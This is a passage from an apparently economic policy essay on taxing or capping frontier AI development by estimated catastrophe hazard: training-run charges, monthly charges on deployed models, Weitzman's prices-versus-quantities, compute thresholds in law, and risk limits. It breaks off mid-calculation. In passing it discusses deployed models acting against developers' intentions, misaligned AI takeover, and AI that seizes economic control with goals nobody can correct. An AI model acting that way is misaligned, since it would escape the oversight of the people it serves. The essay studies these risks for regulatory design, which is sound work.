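Hazard rises much more steeply with time than with capability, because progress speeds up. Compute keeps growing, and more capable models also do AI research faster. Capability doesn't reach the halfway point until month 15.1, so the last three months carry about three quarters of the hazard. They use a much smaller share of the compute. If compute doubles every six months and laboratories devote a constant share of it to research, the last three months account for

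(2³ − 2^2.5) / (2³ − 1) ≈ 0.33,

or about a third of the research compute. The hazard per unit of compute is therefore roughly six times as high in the last three months as in the first 15.

The table divides the scenario into four equal capability steps. It uses the same $10 trillion loss as the six-run example and shows the charge for the step hazard as capability rises.

| Capability | Months taken | Share of research compute | Step hazard | Charge if no catastrophe occurs ($bn) |
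|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 11.0 | 37% | 0.063 | 630 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 4.1 | 31% | 0.110 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.9 | 20% | 0.190 | 1,900 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.0 | 12% | 0.330 | 3,300 |
| Total | 18.0 | 100% | 0.693 | 6,930 |

The last quarter of the capability scale carries about 15 times as much hazard per unit of compute as the first. A flat rate that raised the same total from research compute would charge about $2,540 billion for the first quarter, which is four times the correct amount, and $860 billion for the last, which is about a quarter of the correct amount.

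Expected revenue depends heavily on the chance of survival. At the start of the scenario, there is only a 48% chance of reaching the last quarter without a catastrophe, and a catastrophe during that quarter may cut it short. The expected charge for the last quarter is therefore about $1,170 billion, only twice the $600 billion expected from the first. But a developer about to begin the last quarter should still pay the full rate.

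No company could pay $3.3 trillion for one month of progress, so with these inputs the charge would amount to a ban. However, the inputs are a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates. They combine the AI Futures Project's judgements with further assumptions about the shape of the curve. The calculations come from preprints by a single author.

The total probability is especially uncertain. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% probability of misaligned AI taking over by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. Using 25% for the 18-month scenario would reduce every charge in the table to about a fifth, making the charge for the last quarter $680 billion. Using 5% would make it $120 billion. The charge for the last quarter would still be about five times the charge for the first.

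That ratio depends on a different assumption, the share of hazard in the second half of the capability scale. If the curve is exponential and the second half carries a share q, the hazard per unit rises by a factor of (q/(1 − q))² from the bottom of the scale to the top. A share of 60% gives a factor of 2.25, while 90% gives a factor of 81. The ninefold rise follows from setting the share at 75%, which Gan lists as an assumption.

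### Splitting a run into smaller steps

A charge based on added hazard has the advantage that developers can't reduce it just by splitting up a run. In the scenario, a run that takes capability from 0.5 to 1 owes $5,200 billion. If the developer stops at 0.75 and then begins a second run, it owes $1,900 billion for the first run and $3,300 billion for the second, which is the same total. In general,

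∫ (F₁ to F₂) + ∫ (F₂ to F₃) = ∫ (F₁ to F₃),

where each integral is of k(F) × e^(−S). This holds however steeply the hazard rises. If the developer waits between the two runs and safety knowledge grows in the meantime, the second charge falls, but so does the hazard that it covers.

The linear fee that Sammet and Wale propose shares this advantage, but so does any curved fee if developers pay only the difference between a model's new and old fees, because the intermediate fees then cancel. Linearity only makes the bookkeeping easier. Above any exemption, a tax office charging a linear fee needs to know only how much data the developer added, while a curved fee also requires knowing how much data the model had already been trained on.

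If an exemption applies to each run separately, a developer can avoid the charge by splitting a large run into smaller ones. Suppose the law exempts any run that raises capability by less than 0.05. A developer could go from 0.75 to 1 in six equal steps of about 0.042 and pay nothing, although together the steps add the same hazard as one large run.

A per-run risk limit has the same weakness. Suppose a regulator allows any run whose step hazard gives less than a 5% probability of catastrophe. The last quarter of the scenario would fail as a single run, because its step hazard of 0.33 implies a probability of 28%. If the developer divided it into seven runs with equal hazard, each would carry a probability of 4.6% and pass, but the combined probability would still be 28%. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count the hazard from earlier runs towards the limit.

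Several companies can also share the steps. One might take the frontier from 0.5 to 0.6 and another from 0.6 to 0.75. The charges still sum to the right total if each company pays for its advance over the best model in the world, but a company may keep that model secret. Suppose the best public model is at 0.6 and one company has secretly trained a model that reaches 0.7. If a rival then trains one that reaches 0.75, the rival pays for the whole distance from 0.6, although the secret run had already covered most of it. The first company pays nothing unless it has to report unreleased models. A frontier charge therefore requires a confidential register of unreleased models, and it has to apply when a model is trained rather than when it is released.

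### Measuring capability before and after training

Faivre and Cen list measurement problems among the pitfalls of AI taxes. These problems are especially hard for a frontier charge, because there is no meter for F as there is for FLOPs. The scale has a milestone at each end, and a regulator would need a test to tell whether a model is at 0.6 or 0.7.

The choice of scale can even decide whether marginal and average cost differ. Suppose a regulator replaces F with

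G = (9^F − 1)/8,

which also runs from 0 to 1. The halfway point on the old scale, F = 0.5, becomes G = 0.25. In Gan's scenario, the hazard per unit of G is then 1.39 at every level, and a flat rate per unit of capability is exactly right. The danger of each model is the same as before, but the new scale gives more units to the more dangerous steps. A charge based on added hazard is the same on both scales, because a change in the units of capability also changes the hazard per unit. The regulator must therefore estimate the hazard between two models, and a capability score by itself can't tell it what to charge.

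It also has to make the estimate before training begins. Suppose a developer expects a run to advance the frontier from 0.5 to 0.75. The charge for that advance would be $1,900 billion at the scenario's rates. If the run reaches only 0.6, the charge for the capability gained is about $640 billion.

In the hazard equation, risk depends on capability gained, so the developer should get the other $1,260 billion back. Without a refund, it would pay for hazard the run didn't add, and whoever later advanced from 0.6 to 0.75 would pay for it again. A credit towards the developer's next run would avoid the double payment, unless a rival made that advance first. But if some of the danger comes from attempting a large run, whatever the result, a full refund would be too large.

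Refunds also give developers a reason to make their models look less capable. A company could save hundreds of billions of dollars by failing to find the best way to use its model before the official test. The regulator would need its own evaluators, with enough time and access to look for abilities that the developer had missed or hidden. It might also have to retest models later, since better tools or longer running times can make a model more capable without another training run.

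To set the charge, the regulator has to know how uncertain its forecast is, and in particular how likely the run is to go much further than expected. Even an accurate forecast of the average result would set the charge too low, because the hazard rises so steeply. If the run is equally likely to end at 0.6 or 0.9, its average result is 0.75. The charges for those two outcomes are about $640 billion and $3,660 billion, which average $2,150 billion. Charging for the average result would bring in $250 billion less.

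Charging only for the measured result would remove the need for a forecast, but no one can collect the charge after a catastrophe. In the scenario, the advance from 0.5 to 0.75 has a 32% chance of ending in catastrophe, counting the state hazard over those two months. A $1,900 billion bill sent afterwards would therefore bring in about $1,300 billion on average, less than the roughly $1,600 billion of expected harm from the step hazard alone.

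A deposit before training would secure the payment. It would have to cover the highest level the run could plausibly reach, because a developer that had paid only for the expected result might be unable to pay the rest. For a run that could end at 0.9, the deposit would be $3,660 billion, and the developer would get about $3,000 billion back if the model reached only 0.6. Even if estimates of risk were much lower, having to tie up the deposit would favour the largest companies over smaller ones, including those whose runs were no more dangerous.

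## The case for charging by the month

As Gan notes, a deployed AI model can act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it stays in use. If most of the danger arises this way, a charge on training runs falls on the wrong activity. A developer that deleted a dangerous model after training it would pay as much as one that kept the same model in service for three years. The alternative is to charge for each month in which a dangerous model exists or is in use.

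### The monthly bill

The charge comes from the state part of Gan's hazard equation, h(F) × e^(−S), which is the hazard that a model at capability F adds each month. With L again standing for the loss to other people,

monthly charge = L × h(F) × e^(−S).

The bill depends only on how dangerous the model is now, not on the compute used to train it. The table applies the formula to Gan's 18-month scenario, with the same $10 trillion loss as before, and shows charges for the whole industry.

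| Capability | Month reached at full speed | State hazard per month | Monthly charge ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 24 |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 1.4% | 140 |
| 0.5 | 15.1 | 5.3% | 530 |
| 0.75 | 17.0 | 18% | 1,800 |
| 1 | 18.0 | 60% | 6,000 |

The monthly charge rises about 250-fold, while the step hazard per unit of capability rises only ninefold. The charge rises faster because the scenario attributes half of the danger at every level to state hazard. At full speed, AI passes through the upper levels in a few weeks, so the state hazard per month must be very high there. If state hazard made up only a quarter of the danger, every monthly charge would be half as large. The charges also depend on the scenario's 75% probability of catastrophe. With a 5% probability, the charge at the halfway point would be about $20bn a month instead of $530bn.

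A monthly charge avoids some of the problems of charging for a run in advance. The model already exists, so evaluators can test it instead of forecasting its abilities. The developer doesn't need to put down a deposit for the worst case or claim a refund if the model turns out weaker than expected. Mistakes are also easier to correct. If evaluators discover in the fourth month that a model is twice as dangerous as they thought, they can double the next bill, and they have undercharged for only three months. The developer also has a continuing reason to make the model safer, because every later bill will be half as large if it halves the hazard.

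### The same path in 12 or 24 months

To see how speed affects the two kinds of hazard, suppose an industry can take the same path from one capability level to another in either 12 or 24 months. The path has four equal parts, which take three months each on the fast schedule and six months each on the slow one. For now, safety knowledge stays fixed.

| Part of the path | State hazard per month | State hazard over 12 months | State hazard over 24 months | Step hazard on either schedule |
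|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Second | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Third | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Fourth | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Total | | 4.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% |

Taking twice as long doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, so the total rises from 7.5% to 12%. With a $10 trillion loss, a charge on capability gained would collect $300bn on either schedule, while a monthly charge would collect $450bn on the fast schedule and $900bn on the slow one. Only the monthly charge gives developers a reason to choose the fast schedule, which is safer in this example.

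That conclusion depends on two assumptions, and the first is that the danger ends when the path does. Gan's scenario also assumes this. One possible reason is that an AI that surpasses human experts and is still under control could help align its successors. But if the models at the end of the path remain in use and the state hazard stays at 0.8% a month, the fast schedule carries a 14.1% risk over the first 24 months, with 4.5% from the path and 9.6% from a year at the top level. The slow schedule carries 9.0% over the same period, so moving faster reduces the risk only if the hazard falls after the path ends.

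The second assumption is that nobody learns anything about safety during the extra year. If each extra month of the slow schedule instead removed 8.3% of later hazard, as in Gan's scenario, its state hazard would be about 4.6% and its step hazard about 1.5%. The total would be 6.1%, making the slow schedule safer than the fast one, which has a total of 7.5%. The two would be equally dangerous if each extra month removed about 5.7% of later hazard.

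With learning at Gan's rate, the combined charges would be about $750bn on the fast schedule and $610bn on the slow one, which would give developers the right incentive to slow down. The monthly charge alone would be roughly $450bn on either schedule, giving them almost no reason to do so. The charge on capability gained would fall from $300bn to $150bn, which slightly overstates the benefit of waiting. Each charge alone distorts the incentive because it leaves out one kind of hazard.

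### When faster progress lowers total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the general argument for speed. In the simplest model in their 2024 paper, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. The time spent near each level is inversely proportional to the speed of progress, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the cumulative hazard as

H = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

where δ(A) is the hazard at technology level A. Faster progress over any range of A makes the denominator larger and H smaller. The hazard may rise for a while because dangerous technologies arrive sooner, but society also leaves them behind sooner. If the hazard never falls far enough for H to be finite, a catastrophe is certain eventually and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. Stopping for good is the worst option for long-term survival, because a constant hazard, however small, eventually produces a catastrophe.

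The model doesn't explain why advanced technology would become safer, so they add a policy response. In one version, the hazard is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β,

where x is the share of potential consumption that society doesn't give up for safety, and β is greater than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, a society whose technology doubles can keep the hazard constant by lowering x by 29%, and it still consumes 41% more than before. As people get richer, more consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they choose to give up a larger share. The hazard can then rise at first and fall later, a pattern known as an existential risk Kuznets curve.

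In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They find no tradeoff between consumption and safety below that rate. They also allow for the risk of developing new technology, which they call transition risk. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), if transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it remains positive as long as there is any state risk.

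This argument is weaker support for faster AI development than it may seem, because it is about speeding up all technologies that affect the hazard, including the protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more for safety than speeding up or slowing down research in general. An AI company that trains its next model sooner doesn't necessarily bring forward the safety research, laws and institutions that would make the model less dangerous.

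Their counterexample assumes a hazard of A × (1 + t)^(−2), where the second factor represents safety measures that improve over time regardless of technological progress. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2, and the probability of survival is about 14%. If progress is faster and A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, safety doesn't keep up, so the cumulative hazard is infinite and the probability of survival is zero.

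### When delay adds risk anyway

Even if safety knowledge grows with the calendar, slowing down can add risk. Gan considers a case with a constant state hazard h, no step hazard, and safety knowledge that grows at a steady monthly rate σ, whatever the pace of development. If development takes T months, the cumulative hazard is

H = h × (1 − e^(−σT)) / σ.

The cumulative hazard always rises with T, because one more month adds h × e^(−σT). Later months add less risk than earlier ones, but they still add some. With h at 1% a month and σ at Gan's value of 0.086, the cumulative hazard is 9.1% if development takes 18 months and 11.1% if it takes 36. Every stage of development is equally dangerous here, so delay can't reduce the total by moving a more dangerous stage to a safer date.

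The result can reverse if state hazard rises with capability. Stretching a schedule by 1% adds 1% to the time spent at each level. It also delays a level due in month t by t/100 months, which lowers the hazard at that level by about σt percent. The slower schedule is therefore safer if the hazard-weighted average of σt is greater than 1. At Gan's rate of learning, this means the hazard must come later than month 11.6 on average. If state hazard is constant, the average is never that late, however long the schedule. In Gan's 18-month scenario, three quarters of the hazard comes after month 15.

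Step hazard can also reverse the result, because a delay doesn't add to it and lets developers take the same step with more knowledge. Both reversals depend on progress in safety research. Gan finds that without it, slower development increases risk at every level of research spending in the scenario. With learning and the scenario's rising hazard, a small cut in research from full speed lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083 per month of delay.

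A pause has both effects. If the industry stopped for a year at the halfway point of capability, continued safety research at the usual rate, and then resumed at its former pace, the state hazard during the pause would add about 0.40 to the cumulative hazard. The knowledge gained would remove about 0.67 from the hazard after the pause, so the pause would be worthwhile, with a net reduction of about 0.27. The monthly charge would begin at $530bn and fall to about $190bn by the end of the year.

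### Risk that comes once and risk that lasts

A monthly charge makes no sense if all the danger comes at once. Jones (2024) asks in *The AI Dilemma* when society should continue rapid AI development and when it should stop, given that AI could bring both faster growth and human extinction. He later summarised the problem as AI raising growth to 10% a year but carrying a one-time risk of killing everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner classify this as the kind of transition risk whose total doesn't directly depend on speed.

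The largest acceptable risk depends on how much people value becoming much richer. If life without the new technology is worth V and the faster growth would add G, taking the risk is worthwhile as long as it is below

G / (V + G).

A simplified calculation can use some values from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025). A person has 40 years left to live, values them at 180 times a year's consumption, and discounts the future by 1% a year. AI raises growth from 2% to 10%. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more. At 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same value, while at 2 or 3, the value of consumption has an upper limit, however much the person consumes.

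| Relative risk aversion | Gain from faster growth (years of consumption) | Largest acceptable one-time risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 21% |
| 2 | 14 | 7% |
| 3 | 6 | 3% |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not Jones's own estimates. They count only the welfare of people alive today. Jones finds that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. In the simplified calculation, 40 more years of life would raise the acceptable risk in the bottom row from 3% to about 42%, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

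In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will be developed anyway and estimates how much society should spend on making it safer. The baseline is a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending could remove half of that risk. Jones finds that society should then spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, object that the danger may not come all at once. An AI that has taken control of the economy could begin with goals that suit people and still cause growing side effects, such as pollution or a loss of human agency. If its goals can't be corrected, nobody will deal with these effects in time. They consider two hazard functions, in which C is consumption divided by the minimum people need to survive:

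m = ε × ln C, and

m = M × (1 − e^(−ζ(C − 1))).

In the first formula, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the hazard, and in the second, the hazard rises with consumption but levels off at M. Both are more conservative than an earlier formula in which the hazard grew as a power of consumption.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and consumption starts at the minimum and grows by 28% a year, so its logarithm rises by 0.25 a year. After 10 years the hazard is 0.25% a year. After 40 years it is 1% a year, and the cumulative hazard is 20%. If the logarithm rose half as fast, the cumulative hazard after 40 years would be 10%. Here, unlike in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, growth never leads to a safer stage, so slower growth lowers the risk over any fixed period. With the second function, the growth rate hardly matters once the hazard is close to its limit. With either function,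 the hazard never returns to zero, and extinction is eventually certain.

A monthly charge seems suitable for this kind of lasting hazard, but no one could collect it, because in Growiec and Prettner's scenario people can no longer interfere with the AI's decisions after it takes over. A government would have to charge in advance for all the later months, before anyone handed over control.

### Who would pay

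The monthly bill could go to the company that holds a model's weights (its learned parameters), the company that runs the model for customers, or the people who use it.

Charging users would be the worst choice. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a tax on use falls on low-risk activity and misses training, and he is right about a tax on each request. Suppose a model creates $20bn of expected harm a month simply by being in service, and customers send it 100 billion requests a month. A tax set at the average harm would be 20 cents a request, but one more request for help with a spreadsheet adds almost nothing to the danger. The tax would discourage harmless uses, and the company would pay less if requests fell, even if the hazard stayed the same.

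A fixed monthly charge on the company that runs the model avoids this problem. The bill is $20bn whether customers send one billion requests or 100 billion, so the company has no reason to turn away a harmless request. It still has a reason to withdraw the model if the whole service is worth less than $20bn a month. Some uses may themselves add to the hazard, such as running thousands of copies for days without supervision, and the regulator could charge extra only for those.

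Mowshowitz's point about training also applies to a fixed monthly charge. In the 12-month example, the charge would cover $450bn of the $750bn of expected harm but miss the $300bn that comes from advancing to new levels. Those advances need a separate charge. A tax on sales would also miss some of the state hazard, because a company can use its best model for its own research without selling access to it. The monthly charge therefore has to apply to internal use.

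Billing whoever holds the weights makes sense because the holder knows that the model exists, decides who may run it, and can delete it or prevent its theft. A company that only stores a model offline, under good security, should pay much less than one that runs it, since the stored model has few chances to do anything. If another company runs the model under licence, the holder could pay for the risk of theft and the operator for the risk from use.

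Monthly charging doesn't work for open release, because once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer can't withdraw the model when the bills become too high. The developer has to pay a single charge at release instead, equal to the expected harm from all later months. If the state hazard starts at 0.2% a month and falls at Gan's rate as safety knowledge grows, the total hazard is 2.3% and the charge is about $230bn. If safety knowledge doesn't improve and the model stays as dangerous, the total hazard grows without limit and the charge approaches the full $10 trillion.

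## The case for a limit instead of a price

A charge lets the developer decide whether a run is worth the money, while a limit forbids anything above a set amount of compute, capability or risk. The usual argument for limits is that if a regulator sets a price slightly too low, developers may do much more of a dangerous activity than it intended, whereas with a limit it at least knows the maximum amount.

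### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when this argument holds in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). In his model, a regulator must choose a single price or a fixed quantity before it knows what the activity is worth to firms. Applied to training, each further unit of compute is worth less to a developer than the one before, and it may also do more harm. Let b be the amount by which the marginal value falls with each unit, and d the amount by which the marginal harm rises. The variance σ² describes the regulator's uncertainty about how much developers value compute. If both curves are straight lines, then on average

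advantage of the price over the limit = σ² × (b − d) / (2b²).

The price is better if b is larger than d, and the limit is better if marginal harm rises faster than marginal value falls.

Suppose a regulator expects the two curves to cross at 100 units of compute. It can cap compute at 100 units or set the price that it expects will lead developers to use 100. With each extra unit, the marginal value falls by $1m and the marginal harm rises by $4m. Now suppose developers value every unit $10m more than the regulator expected. At the fixed price they use 110 units, because the value of a unit has to fall by $10m before they stop. The best amount is 102, since the gap between marginal value and marginal harm closes by $5m with each unit. The cap is therefore 2 units too low, which costs society $10m, while the price leads developers to use 8 units too many, which costs $160m. The losses are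 the same if developers value each unit $10m less than expected, so the cap is better by $150m on average, as the formula gives.

With the slopes reversed, the price leads to 102.5 units and costs society about $0.6m, against $10m for the cap. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) explain that when firms' costs are nearly flat, a small error in the price causes a large change in quantity, which is very harmful if the damage rises steeply.

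The case for a cap is strongest when there is a known threshold above which risk rises sharply. In the six-run example, the fifth run adds about $39m of expected harm per unit of compute and the sixth adds about $488m. A price based on the harm from the fifth run would allow far too much compute beyond it.

### A charge that rises with the harm

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell replied in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002) that the disadvantage comes from using a single price. If the charge rises with the harm, so that firms pay for the harm each unit adds, the regulator doesn't need to know how much they value the activity. In the example above, developers would pay $4m more for each successive unit and would choose exactly 102 units, or 98 if they valued compute less than expected. This charge works better than both the cap and the flat price because it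 uses developers' knowledge of what compute is worth to them.

The sixth run adds $500bn of expected harm. The table shows society's gain or loss under a flat charge and under a cap if the run is worth $300bn or $600bn to its developer and nothing to anyone else. The flat charge is $42bn, which a regulator would calculate from the first five runs. The cap is low enough to prevent the sixth run.

| Value to the developer | Flat charge of $42bn | Charge of $500bn | Cap |
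|---|---|---|---|
| $300bn | Run goes ahead: −$200bn | Run stops: $0 | Run stops: $0 |
| $600bn | Run goes ahead: +$100bn | Run goes ahead: +$100bn | Run stops: $0 |

If the two values are equally likely, the flat charge loses $50bn on average, the cap breaks even and the $500bn charge gains $50bn. The cap never beats the $500bn charge, and it beats the flat charge only if the chance that the run is worth $600bn is below two-thirds.

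Any charge between $300bn and $600bn would stop the first developer and allow the second, but the regulator still has to know that the sixth run is much more dangerous than the fifth.

### When nobody knows the curve

Uncertainty about the harm is not by itself a reason to prefer a cap. Suppose the sixth run would cause either $100bn or $900bn of expected harm, with equal probability, and neither the developer nor the regulator knows which. A charge of $500bn, the average, still allows only the run worth $600bn, which has an expected net benefit of $100bn.

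Not knowing where a threshold is weakens Weitzman's case for a cap. Suppose everyone knows that crossing the threshold adds $500bn of expected harm, but the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 341 and 1,365 units of total compute. Each further unit in that range then adds the same $488m of expected harm. Although actual harm jumps at the threshold, expected harm rises at a constant rate across the range, so d is zero and a single price per unit is exactly right. A cap would have to be below the threshold to prevent a crossing, and the regulator doesn't know where that is.

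The case for a cap becomes stronger again if the most valuable runs are also the most dangerous. This is plausible, because greater capability can increase both profits and risk. Weitzman's comparison then has another term:

advantage of the price = σ² × (b − d) / (2b²) − covariance / b.

The covariance is positive when the marginal value to developers and the marginal harm tend to be high together. Suppose the sixth run is equally likely to be worth $300bn and cause $100bn of expected harm, or to be worth $600bn and cause $900bn. The regulator can't tell which kind it is, so it charges the average expected harm of $500bn. That stops the first kind, which would have brought a net gain of $200bn, and allows the second, which brings a net loss of $300bn. The charge therefore loses $150bn on average, while a cap that excludes the sixth run loses nothing. A regulator who could tell the two kinds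 apart would do better than either policy by charging each run its own expected harm.

A cap can also protect against an estimate of harm that is too low. If the harm is really $800bn and the regulator charges $500bn, a developer who values the run at $600bn goes ahead, and society loses $200bn on net. But the regulator may have used the same low estimate to set the cap. If it thought the sixth run was safe enough, it would have set a cap that allowed that run.

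### When the developer cannot pay

A charge after the fact fails if the damage exceeds the developer's assets. A company worth $1 trillion that causes a $10 trillion catastrophe can pay at most a tenth of the damage. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, the expected damage is $500bn, but the company expects to lose only $50bn. It therefore goes ahead with a run worth $300bn, even though the expected damage is greater.

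A charge in advance errs toward too much caution instead. A developer who can't raise $500bn can't begin the run, even if the run is worth $600bn. For any company without enough money, the charge works like a cap, which is safe but blocks some runs worth making.

Guerreiro and colleagues examine this problem in a model where a developer can test an AI system on some users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. Taxes can't exceed the developer's sales revenue in the same period. Under this cap, a tax on actual damage doesn't lead to the right decision about either testing or full release. A tax on expected damage leads to the right decision about full release, but the developer generally tests the system on too many users. If the regulator instead limits the size of the test and then approves or forbids full release, the developer's ability to pay doesn't matter.

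### When developers are more optimistic than the regulator

A developer may also consider its system safer than the regulator does. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a tax on actual damage works if the two agree about the risk, but a more optimistic developer expects a smaller bill and releases systems that the regulator would have stopped. In the six-run example, a developer that puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5% instead of 5% expects to pay for only $50bn of harm.

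Charging in advance removes most of this problem, because the bill depends on the regulator's estimate. But the developer bears some of the harm itself and underestimates that part, so the tax has to include a correction. Testing needs another correction, because an optimistic developer thinks a test is more likely to lead to a profitable release and so is willing to test on more people. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers, a developer who sees twice as much benefit relative to cost will choose a test four times as large.

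To calculate these corrections, the regulator must know what the developer believes, and developers can reduce their taxes by pretending to be pessimistic. With an ordinary tax, the regulator can at best set one rate for developers with different beliefs, which generally gives the wrong test size for each of them. A limit on the test size works for all of them because they are all at least as optimistic as the regulator and therefore use the full allowance.

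Two of the model's assumptions favour limits, so this result is weaker support for them than it first appears. The regulator knows how much users value the system, which removes the uncertainty that gives prices an advantage in Weitzman's comparison. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the tax is the same for every user. They note that a tax would work as well as the limit if it jumped to take all of a developer's revenue whenever the developer departed from the efficient choice, but a tax like that is effectively a limit.

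### What compute thresholds in law trigger

Existing laws use compute thresholds, but they don't cap compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

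California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500m in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold.

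The cost of these duties depends little on how far a model is above the threshold. A developer planning a run of 10²⁷ FLOP has the same duties as one planning a run just over 10²⁶, so the laws give it almost no reason to choose the smaller run.

The thresholds make more sense as a way of choosing which models to examine. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend using compute only as a first filter, because it is easy to measure and forecast but a very imperfect proxy for risk. A fixed filter weakens as training becomes more efficient, just as a fixed rate per FLOP does.

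### Limits on the risk itself

A more direct rule would limit the probability of a given harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that caps, in percentage points, how much an AI system may raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage. Other industries already have limits like this. US aviation rules allow a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely.

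Koessler and colleagues think that such limits are right in principle but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to enforce them strictly. A company that must stay below a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how particular capabilities could lead to harm. Companies could then identify which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safety measures would bring it back down. Day-to-day decisions would still take the risk limit into account but would rely mainly on tests for those capabilities, which are easier to carry out than estimates of risk.

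Someone still has to choose the limit, which Koessler and colleagues note involves trade-offs such as how to weigh potential harms against benefits and how much to consider the cost of safety measures. A regulator who sets a limit has to compare the harm with developers' benefits, whereas one who sets a corrective charge only has to estimate the harm, because developers make the comparison themselves.

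### One percent per company per month

The AI Futures Project's pacing proposals include an example of a risk limit, which requires companies to incur less than 1% existential risk per month. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates.

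The 1% figure comes from the worked example behind the 75% risk in Gan's scenario. Regulation reduces that risk to about 40%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Dividing that hazard among three companies over 18 months gives about 0.95% per company per month. The 1% is therefore an average, and the AI Futures Project says the monthly maximum would be higher, since the early months would probably be less dangerous.

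The group calls even this level "enormously high" and compares it with the aviation limit of one in a billion per hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times that limit, and the failure would be much worse than a plane crash.

The limit controls the rate of risk but not the total. If three companies each incurred a 1% risk of catastrophe a month for 18 months, the total probability would be about 42%. If regulation stretched development to 30 months and the monthly risk stayed the same, it would be 59%. With six companies, it would be 66% after only 18 months.

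A limit also gives companies no reason to reduce the risk once they are below it. If a catastrophe would cause a $10 trillion loss, a risk of 1% a month means $100bn of expected harm each month that the company doesn't pay for. Reducing the risk to 0.5% would halve that harm but save the company nothing. A charge on the remaining risk would fix this and could operate alongside the limit. British nuclear regulation uses a similar combination. According to Koessler and colleagues, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

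The AI Futures Project prefers a risk limit to limits on compute if regulators can enforce it well. A company could stay within it by using safer but less efficient methods or by withdrawing a model that behaved badly, not only by slowing down. But companies would press assessors to find their systems safe, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. The group also thinks a risk limit might not encourage enough long-term safety research. Limits on compute are cruder, but it is easier to prove that a company has broken them.

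### Compute trading in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario about how the United States and China could control AI development together. The group calls its main plan, Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both could inspect. They would agree on a maximum level of capability, raise it together, and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI would be comparable to the most capable humans.

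In the plan, compute permits affect how quickly the world can expand its use of AI, while the ceiling on capability determines how dangerous the next model can be. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the scenario for a podcast, say that nations use a compute cap-and-trade system to limit growth to one doubling a year, and that the proceeds fund a dividend for citizens. The permit price would reflect demand for compute, not the danger of a run.

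Both limits depend on knowing where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive. Consumer chips could open another gap. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if their production seemed likely to roughly double, the options under the plan would include extending cap-and-trade to them or redesigning them so that they couldn't train AI.

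One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised an objection like Barnett's, that a better algorithm could make modest hardware enough for superhuman AI. Another commenter replied that Plan A also tries to slow the discovery of such algorithms.

### How much safety research a ceiling requires

A ceiling on risk is useful only if developers can stay below it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a government can promise both a ceiling and a limit on delay, where the limit is meant to keep a rival country from taking the lead. He uses the same 18-month scenario as in his hazard equation. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, so development can take at most 30 months.

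At full speed, the hazard exceeds this ceiling from month 13.1. With no safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Even if laboratories devoted all their compute to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so compliance would take at least

ln(57) / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months,

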